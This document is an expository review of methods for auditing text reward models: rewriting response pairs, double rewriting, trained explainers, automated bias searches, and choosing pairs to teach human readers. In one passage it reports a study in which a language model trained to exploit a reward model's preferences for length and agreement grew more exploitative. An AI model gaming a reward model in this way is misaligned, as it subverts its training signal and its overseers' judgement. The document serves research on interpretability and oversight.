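In the older theory, using rewritten pairs instead of natural ones makes little difference to a program, because it can usually solve the equations from three natural pairs together. A person can't easily do that, but can take in three rewritten pairs one at a time. Rewriting also covers some of the feature teaching that Haug and colleagues left to a separate step, since the edited words show the reader where to look.

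If the auditor shows only which version of a rewritten pair won, the reader learns the sign of one weight but not its size. Ten such pairs could establish the signs of ten weights and still leave the reader unable to predict whether an accurate, hesitant answer beats a confident, wrong one. To make that predictable, the auditor has to show the scores or edit two properties in opposite directions. The second option recreates the kind of trade-off in the merging-car example.

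### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever property they had asked it to edit. They show the consequences with movie reviews scored by the reward model FsfairX, using a property that should not affect the score: whether a review starts with a vowel. One of the reviews starts with a vowel and is full of typos.

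| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 because typos lowered the original's score and GPT-4o removed them when rewriting. This difference could be mistaken for a penalty on opening vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because GPT-4o removed the typos from both.

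Reber and colleagues average this second difference over many responses. To test the method, they took reviews that started with a vowel and added typos to a share of their words. As that share grew, the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero, and so did the simple difference in average scores between reviews with and without the property. The estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

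Double rewriting provably gives the correct average effect of a property under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on the direction of the edit. The second is that the property and the side effects add separately to the reward, which is a small part of assuming a linear reward.

The assumption that an editor makes the same unintended changes in both directions can easily fail. Typos cancel out because the editor removes them in both directions. But an editor might make an answer more confident by deleting ten words of hedging and less confident by adding ten. The two rewrites would then differ in length as well as confidence, and further rounds of rewriting would repeat the problem.

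Adding a property may also change the score by more or less than removing it does. If the reward were linear, an edit of a given size would move the score equally far in both directions. Reber and colleagues found that the average effect among responses that already have a property can differ substantially from the average among those that don't, so they estimate the two separately.

On leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects than the plain comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. This can't fully explain the preference in every model, since Fein and colleagues found an effect of length when they padded the same solutions. But an auditor who sorts a pool by length and compares the scores could badly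 overstate the effect. Double rewriting avoids this mistake and cost only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

### Training an explainer on the reward model's scores

In September 2026, He and colleagues dropped the fixed list altogether. Their system, RewardExplainer, trains a small language model, the *explainer*, to name the properties itself:

1. GPT-4o reads 4,825 scored pairs and writes short descriptions of behaviour that might explain each preference. The explainer learns to imitate these.
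2. The explainer proposes several properties for each of 4,000 pairs, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it".
3. Another language model checks that the higher-scored response clearly has the property and that the lower-scored one lacks it or has much less of it. It also copies out a few short phrases as evidence.
4. Working from these phrases, an editor adds the property to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. The property passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
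5. A method called direct preference optimization then trains the explainer to favour properties that passed over ones that didn't.

He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three properties for each. For comparison, GPT-4o picked three attributes per pair from Jiang and colleagues' list, or wrote its own properties without any training. These are the results for FsfairX:

| Source of the properties | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both | Preference prediction |
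|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 74.47% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| Explainer before step 5 | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% | 73.56% |
| Explainer after step 5 | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 91.56% |

Training the explainer to imitate GPT-4o left it slightly worse than GPT-4o. All of the improvement came from step 5, where the explainer learned from the reward model's scores. On two other reward models, 41.43% and 45.32% of the best explainers' properties passed both tests.

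Preference prediction rose from about 74% to 91.56% in a test where a language model saw both responses in a pair and one property, and picked the response that should score higher if that property were the only criterion. The explainer had written the property for that same pair, knowing which response had won. A description that fits the winner will therefore do well even if the property doesn't affect the reward model's score. An auditor needs to know whether someone who has learned a property from one set of pairs can predict the results of another, and this test doesn't measure that.

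### What passing and failing mean

Even the best explainer's properties failed at least one test 51.56% of the time. Many of these properties were presumably plausible but had no effect on the reward model's scores. Others may have been true but hard to test, because the editor can decline if no small edit would work, and a property may raise the score of one response but not the other. For example, numbered steps might improve the score of a thorough answer but not that of a one-line answer.

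Side effects can also make a true property fail. Suppose the property itself adds e to the score, and the editor's other changes add s whether the editor adds or removes the property. Adding the property then changes the score by s + e, and removing it changes the score by s − e. The property passes only if the first change is positive and the second is negative, so e must be larger than |s|.

In the movie-review example, e is 0 and s is 2. Both edits would raise the score, so the starting vowel would fail the removal test. RewardExplainer compares its edits with the originals instead of rewriting twice, but it requires success in both directions, which gives it some of the same protection. However, a real effect of 0.5 would also fail this requirement.

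Passing both tests doesn't prove that a property affects the score either, because a change of any size counts. If a property has no effect and the edits move each score up or down at random, it will pass both tests one time in four. If every effective property passed and a quarter of the others did too, a pass rate of 48.44% would mean that only 31% were effective and about a third of the passes were luck. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the fixed attributes passed less than a quarter of the time. Requiring a minimum change in score would help to distinguish real effects from chance.

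Some side effects pass both tests. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer's property was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response had rambled about cattle having wings. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. This edit made the response direct, but it also added a clear, correct answer that had been missing. A cleaner edit, which moved the correct answer to the end of the higher-scored response, lowered that response's score by only 1.312, about half as large a change.

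An explanation can name a property that does affect the reward and still mislead a reader. In one example, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.812 to a worked solution that arrived at 24, and 2.391 to a bare answer of 4. The explainer correctly identified the step-by-step working as a reason for the higher score, and removing the steps lowered that score by 3.586 points. But someone reading only the description would naturally assume that the steps were correct.

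### Six suspected biases

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B. They started with 50 pairs that people had compared as well. They kept a property only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then filtered and merged what was left into six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats what the answer has already said
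- formal or polished wording
- repetition of details from the user's own message
- extra topics that the user didn't ask about
- more decisive wording, such as "You should expect" in place of "You can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as a confidence of 80–90%

The last two may confuse a reader, since one favours sounding sure and the other favours admitting doubt. Perhaps both make an answer sound like an expert wrote it, but nobody has tested this seventh hypothesis.

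All six are only suspected, because the property that raised a response's reward model score may not be the reason people voted against it. The list may also come from far fewer than 50 pairs, since only pairs where the reward model's ranking differed from the human vote could contribute.

He and colleagues checked whether the list was useful by writing these biases into the worse responses of other pairs and retraining the reward model to still prefer the better ones. On the benchmark of good and flawed responses from *HARVE*, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the list accounts for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. On a benchmark built around biases, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data, so the list accounts for a larger share of the gain there.

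They also condensed the explanations of 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, good and bad. One is for plain answers without digressions, and another is for answers that add background and wider implications. Both may be accurate for the pairs they came from, but a reader who knows both still can't tell which applies to a new pair. Fifteen preferences are also more than most people could keep in mind.

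### Properties that no response in the pool has

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases that nobody had listed. They wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice and opinions on politicians, and had several language models answer prompts on each. Another language model read responses to the same prompt in order of score and proposed properties that might raise the score. An editor wrote each property into ordinary responses, the reward model scored both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which was better. The researchers kept properties that raised the score but made the response worse in Claude's judgement, then generated variations on them and repeated the process, for five rounds in total.

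Wang and colleagues compared each response with a single rewrite, so they needed another way to deal with side effects. They used three editors, each from a different company, and accepted a bias only if it showed up with at least two. This guards against one editor's mistakes, but not against habits they all share, such as correcting typos.

The search produced 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and the final tests confirmed 10. The model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words, and it also gave higher scores to invented content. In one rewritten pair, a user asks whether a newspaper printed a correction. In the original response, the assistant says it can't provide such information. The edited response adds a denial from a made-up editor-in-chief, Jane Doe.

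Triple spacing and four other candidates appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses. Rewriting creates the examples that such a pool lacks.

Something still has to suggest the property. Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this by planting preferences for three easily detected properties, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". The model often proposed the right property even when random noise largely obscured the planted preference. It did best when responses with the property and responses without it were both fairly common. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials, but the first round could clearly miss a preference for goblins if only a few responses mentioned them. Later rounds might find it by varying other proposals. With the same number of candidates, five rounds of variation did better than one large batch, although Wang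 and colleagues ran each version only once.

Some of the edits also changed more than one property. To test one candidate, an editor added a description of mistakes that get people caught to the refusal "I can't fulfill that request", lengthening it from 5 words to 29. Wang and colleagues had told the editors to keep the length about the same, but adding a list of mistakes to a five-word refusal necessarily makes it longer. A reader could reasonably conclude that the reward model gives curt refusals lower scores.

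Biases like these might not reach a chatbot. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never write anything like triple-spaced text during training. They think such biases are still worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which ones training will bring out.

### Robots that use words

Robotics researchers have also begun to describe features in words, but they still use lists of features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction together with demonstrations and marks which parts of the robot's state matter. The reward model then learns to ignore the rest. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to infer what the person meant. People don't have to specify the relevant features for every task, but the language model can only choose among quantities that the robot already measures.

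*Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, keeps even more of the old approach. It uses a linear reward with features from a given list. GPT-5.2 reads a description of the task and removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then asks, in words, only about the remaining features.

Text properties have no measurement behind them, so the description defines the property, and the editor's reading of that description determines which text the reward model scores. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to make a response more helpful produces different edits from one that also asks for additional relevant information. Two auditors could therefore both report the effect of "helpfulness" after testing different properties.

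### Who has read the pairs

None of the main experiments with text reward models in these studies used human readers. Language models proposed the properties, made the edits and judged the results. Wang and colleagues came closest to a teaching experiment when they showed a language model some rewritten pairs and had it guess which property the editor had changed. A second language model judged the guess essentially right in the vast majority of cases. This suggests that rewritten pairs make the property easy to spot, at least for a language model, which doesn't tire or skim. It doesn't show that the reader could then predict scores for natural pairs, where many properties differ at once.

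The evidence from people comes from experiments with robots. Participants in the delivery-robot experiments did better on hard tests when successive maps differed as little as possible, which is the closest anyone has come to testing rewritten pairs on people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* adds a small study in which 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. They knew the arm should keep the mug upright and low, and stay away from a laptop and from people. Before giving new demonstrations, they either got no guidance, watched the robot carry out the task, or were told which feature it was unsure about.

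People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had trouble with, although they knew all four possibilities. When the robot named the feature, nearly everyone focused their demonstrations on it. The robot also learned a better reward from these demonstrations (p < 0.001), but the analysis gave extra weight to the named feature only in that condition. When every condition used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant.

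The participants were teaching the robot, not trying to infer its reward, so the study is only indirect evidence about readers of text. Still, it gives a reason not to show readers examples and leave them to work out the property alone. Five of the 12 participants preferred to hear the feature named and five preferred to watch the robot, some of the latter because watching gave them something concrete to correct. An auditor can easily offer both by printing the description next to the rewritten pair.

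## Choosing pairs that rule out rival explanations

After a language model has proposed explanations and rewriting has eliminated the worst, several usually remain. The auditor needs pairs that let a reader tell them apart. The robot methods distinguished between weight vectors by repeatedly showing the example that contradicted the most candidates, and the same procedure can be applied to explanations in words. The version below is an illustration. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on a text reward model with human readers.

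### One pair against three rivals

Suppose a reader is considering four explanations for why a reward model scores one response above another: the response is longer, sounds more confident, is more list-like, or is more accurate. Each explanation predicts a winner for any pair of responses that differ on the property it names.

In many natural pairs, one response is longer, more accurate and more confident, and also uses more lists. If it wins, the result fits all four explanations, so the reader can't rule any of them out. A more useful pair could answer a medical question in two ways, with one answer short, wrong and confident, in a single paragraph, and the other longer, correct and hedged, in a list. If the confident answer wins, the result rules out length, lists and accuracy, leaving confidence.

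If each of four properties were equally likely to favour either response, independently of the others, tone would favour one response and the remaining three properties the other in one natural pair out of eight. With ten properties, only one pair in 512 would separate tone from the other nine in this way. Real properties tend to occur together, so an auditor may need an editor to write the pair.

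Fein and colleagues made answers that can serve this purpose. They took a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, each with and without a hedge, and specified how a good reward model should rank the four. The correct direct answer should come first, followed by the correct hedged one, the wrong hedged one and the wrong direct one. Comparing the correct hedged answer with the wrong direct one is revealing because the accurate answer has the less confident tone.

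### Three ways to be wrong

A fifth explanation might be that the reward model favors the more confident response on medical questions and the more accurate one on everything else. The medical pair doesn't rule this out, because the explanation predicts its result. A geography pair that sets tone against accuracy would rule it out if the confident response won again, but only because the explanation specifies what happens outside medicine. Even then, the model might favor confidence only on medical and geography questions, and a similar exception would remain possible for any subject the auditor hasn't shown.

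Such exceptions are realistic, because people's preferences vary with the subject. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people rated chatbot responses 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. In conversations about controversial topics, this effect was 1.68 points larger, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was smaller. A reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn weights that depend on the subject.

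Elimination also goes wrong if the reward is a weighted sum. Take the earlier reward model with weights of 0.8 on accuracy, 0.48 on confident tone and 0.36 on lists, and suppose it ignores length. If the confident response is ahead by 2 units on tone and behind by half a unit on both accuracy and lists, its lead is

2 × 0.48 − 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.38

The confident response wins, so the reader rules out accuracy, even though accuracy has the largest weight. If the responses had differed by 1 unit on each property, the confident response would have lost by 0.68. The pair shows only that its difference in tone outweighs its differences in the other properties combined.

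Vision researchers have run into a similar problem with images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. They use these images to test which of the two a program relies on. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people could identify the shape in 78% of such images but the texture in only 42%. A program that goes by shape may therefore just be using the clearer cue. In the replacement images Kim et al. designed, people identified 99% of shapes and 87% of textures. An auditor should likewise check that a pair doesn't set an obvious difference in tone against a barely noticeable difference in accuracy.

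Real reward models sometimes favor one property in such pairs and sometimes the other. When the correct answer was hedged, Fein and colleagues' models chose it less often, but still in many cases. A reader who rejects an explanation after a single contrary pair would rule out tone after one pair and accuracy after another, leaving no explanation. It would be better to show both results and explain that each property affects the model's choice. This would also provide coverage, which seemed to help people in the driving experiments.

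The third failure is the hardest to notice. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer the question in their first sentence. Confident responses often do this, including the one in the medical pair. The reader rules out every other candidate explanation and becomes certain, wrongly, that the model rewards confident tone.

A longer list makes this less likely but can't prevent it, since any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. Some rival explanations may also be nearly impossible to separate. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Beigi and others, in which a detector trained to catch exploitation of a reward model's preference for length also caught exploitation of its preference for agreement, and vice versa. Training a language model to exploit one preference also increased its exploitation of the other.

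Even an explanation that predicts well may combine several properties. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a program that describes how two language models differ. The program keeps a description only if another model can use it to tell which of the two wrote a new response. The descriptions that pass can mix tone, style, stance and content.

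Testing the surviving explanation on new pairs can expose it if it is wrong. If it gets one pair in five wrong, the probability that at least one of ten new pairs will contradict it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The auditor can also keep "none of these" on the list, so that the reader doesn't have to accept the last remaining explanation.

### The greedy algorithm on a table

The auditor can organise all this in a table of pairs and explanations:

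1. For every pair, record which response each explanation predicts will win.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and mark the wrong predictions.
3. Choose an explanation with no wrong predictions as the one to teach.
4. Show the reader the pair that contradicts the most rivals still standing.
5. Repeat step 4 until no rivals are left, or no pair contradicts those that are.

Here is a small pool in which the confident response always wins:

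| Pair | Subject | Winner is ahead on | Loser is ahead on | Rivals contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicine | All four | Nothing | None |
| B | Medicine | Tone, length | Lists, accuracy | Lists, accuracy |
| C | Medicine | Tone, lists | Length, accuracy | Length, accuracy |
| D | Medicine | Tone | Length, lists, accuracy | Length, lists, accuracy |
| E | Geography | Tone | Accuracy | Accuracy, "tone only in medicine" |

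The algorithm picks D, which contradicts three rivals, and then E, which contradicts the last one. Without D, it would need B, C and E.

Greedy selection can't do too badly. If the best possible set has t pairs, those pairs together contradict every rival, so at any stage at least one of them contradicts at least 1/t of the remaining rivals. The greedy choice contradicts at least as many. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models that judge responses, uses a list of 87 attributes. If one of them were the right explanation and two pairs could rule out the other 86, each greedy choice would remove at least half of the remaining rivals. The number left would fall to at most 43, 21, 10, 5, 2, 1 and then 0, so seven pairs would always be enough.

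The guarantee holds only if the correct explanation never predicts the wrong winner and the pool has at least one pair that contradicts each rival. The first condition is hard to meet, since fewer than half of the properties from RewardExplainer's best explainer passed both rewriting tests on FsfairX. The guarantee also assumes that the reader derives from each explanation the same predictions that are in the table, drops an explanation once a pair contradicts it, and doesn't think of new ones. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) relaxes the assumption that readers drop contradicted explanations. It proves a guarantee for greedy teaching of learners who switch between explanations at random.

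The attribute list in *JudgeProfile* also shows how hard it could be to match the table's attributes to the distinctions a reader makes. Seven of the 87 attributes concern how sure a response sounds, including confidence, assertiveness, hedging and calibration, and a reader may treat them all as one.

### Language models as stand-in readers

An auditor could replace the strict eliminator with a more realistic learner model. Testing every candidate set of pairs on people would take too long, but a language model could simulate the reader thousands of times. These simulated readers imitate people fairly well on simple puzzles, but much less reliably when they have to predict another model's answers.

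In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had language models learn made-up words such as "wudsy" from labelled objects that varied in size, colour and shape. The language models matched people's learning at least as well as the best Bayesian models did.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) kept the Bayesian reasoning but used a language model to propose the explanations. Its simulated learner keeps a small set of rival explanations, each written as a sentence and a short program. After every example, the language model revises the set, and the programs show how well each explanation fits. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, a learner that considered five proposals at a time predicted people's average accuracy far better than an older model that searched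 up to 500,000 programs.

Their learner also reproduces the effect of example order on people. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 first tend to think the category is numbers around 30, and they keep this idea after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An eliminating learner would reach the same conclusion in either order. If an auditor starts with a pair like A, where all four properties point the same way, the reader could settle on length before seeing the useful pairs. Starting with D seems safer, though nobody has tested this with text.

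Language models can also be more suggestible than people. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) compares them with children. The instructions misleadingly suggested a rule about matching colours, and the language models always proposed that rule first. The paper lists this among the key differences from children.

For text, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, studied what they call *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether an explanation of one answer lets people predict a model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to say the same of penguins. One of their two tasks was close to an auditor's. A language model picked the better of two responses and explained its choice, and annotators inferred what it would pick in other cases. (The model was an ordinary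 chatbot following a prompt, not a reward model with a score.)

They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Who made the predictions | Factual questions | Choosing between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but people agreed so little about choices between responses that this is a weak test. Chen, Zhong and colleagues then used GPT-4 in place of human readers for that task, so it was predicting its own choices from its own explanations. It was correct 91.5% to 93.0% of the time, counting only cases where it judged that the explanation implied an answer.

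A later comparison, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, is less encouraging. A language model standing in for the reader made the same yes-or-no prediction as people about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Explanations raised the accuracy of a stronger stand-in by about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker one by about 31, compared with 2 points for people. Part of that gap may be due to scoring, since the stand-ins could decline to guess. Still, an auditor who tested explanations only on language models could badly overestimate how much they would teach a person.

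People also made mistakes because they trusted the explanations too much. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Stand-ins can also succeed without learning anything from the material. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the labels that a program would give to texts such as movie reviews. The program was wrong on half the test items, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70% with only the task description and label names, and no examples or explanations. They must have guessed many of the program's mistakes from general knowledge. Adding explanations changed few of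 their predictions, and explicitly telling them to imitate the program generally lowered their scores.

Hiding the label names created another loophole, because the best-scoring "explanation" was then one that just revealed which hidden label was which. In a test with a reward model, a stand-in might similarly pick the response it already prefers. To check for this, the auditor can run the stand-in with and without the chosen pairs, and credit the pairs only with the difference. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more items on which the program is wrong, and using several language models. Each pair should also appear in both orders, as in *JudgeProfile*, because a language model may favour whichever response comes first.

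Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested something closer to learning from chosen pairs. One language model labelled texts according to a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model tried to describe the criterion from the labelled texts. The researchers then applied the original criterion and the description to new texts. They compared the resulting labels rather than relying on the wording, because a description could sound right but not work on new texts.

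Of 1,270 criteria, 65 seemed likely to remain hard to recover however capable the models became. Many of these concerned identity or social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. Giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help. People may do better. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those. So when a stand-in fails to find the pattern in a set of pairs, a person might still find it.

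Simulated people have proved unreliable in other roles too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared real and simulated users of AI agents. Even for users in the United States, where the researchers expected the closest match, the simulation's estimates of the agents' success rates were off by about 15 percentage points on average. It underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. Simulated people may be good enough for discarding hopeless sets of pairs, but real people would still have to try the rest.

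### Checking what the reader believes

The auditor can ask readers what they have concluded instead of predicting it. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) worked out when this kind of checking helps a teacher whose learner eliminates explanations that don't fit the examples. If the learner has no preference among the remaining explanations, or always ranks them in the same order, then in the worst case checking is no better than choosing all the examples in advance. Checking can help when the learner prefers explanations close to its current one.

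People seem to learn in the second way. Chen, Singla and colleagues showed 215 people a grid with some green and blue cells, and asked them to draw one or two rectangles that contained all the green cells and no blue ones. When the cells changed, people tended to adjust their drawing as little as possible. If either one or two rectangles would fit both before and after the change, they kept the same number in 68% to 81% of trials. (The software let them drag the edges of a rectangle, which may have encouraged small changes.)

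The researchers then taught 200 people a hidden drawing by revealing one cell at a time. A teacher that responded to each person's current rectangles needed significantly fewer cells than greedy elimination, which beat random choice. The advantage was largest when people started with two rectangles and the answer was one. When the answer was two rectangles, greedy elimination did almost as well.

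A reader of text could hold a similarly overcomplicated belief, such as that the reward model scores medical answers by tone and coding answers by lists, when it scores both by tone. Greedy selection might use several pairs to test length and accuracy, which this reader has already dismissed. An auditor who knew this belief would start with a coding question and compare an answer that has the preferred tone with one that uses lists.

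Unlike the rectangles, which were visible on the screen, a reader's explanation is hidden, so the auditor can ask the reader to write it down. This may also reveal an explanation that is missing from the table. After pair D, for instance, a reader might write "short answers win", because the confident response was also the shorter one. The auditor can add this to the table and show pair B, in which the longer response wins. People don't always follow the rules they write, so the auditor should also ask for predictions on a few pairs where the remaining explanations predict different winners. A few pairs are enough only if the reader's explanation is in the table. If the auditor can't assume that it is, the theorems about black-box learners imply that the auditor needs to quiz the reader on the whole pool.

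The robot tests in *Value Alignment Verification*, by Brown and colleagues, suggest a much shorter final exam. Suppose a reader knows that only accuracy and tone matter in some set of pairs, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0.48. The auditor asks two questions:

- Which wins if one response is ahead by 1 unit on accuracy and the other by 1.5 on tone? The accurate one does, by 0.8 to 0.72.
- Which wins if the lead on tone is 1.8 units? The confident one does, by 0.864 to 0.8.

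A reader who answers both correctly, and who adds up the two properties with fixed weights, must give accuracy between 1.5 and 1.8 times the weight of tone. The auditor can then be sure that this reader will correctly predict every pair in which the lead on tone is less than 1.5 or more than 1.8 times the opposing lead on accuracy. But the auditor has to insist on a definite answer, because a reader who always answers "they might tie" would be hard to contradict. Brown and colleagues point out a similar problem with a reward of zero for everything, which is consistent with any behaviour.

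As with robots, this works only if the reader uses the same features as the tester. If a reader passed because one response "sounded like a doctor", two correct answers would be almost no help in predicting the reader's answer on the next pair.

Without shared features, the auditor has to test the reader on a random sample of new pairs. If the reader predicts 20 out of 20 correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that the reader's error rate is below about 14%. This bound applies only to pairs from the same pool, so it may not hold for responses that a language model produces after training on the reward.
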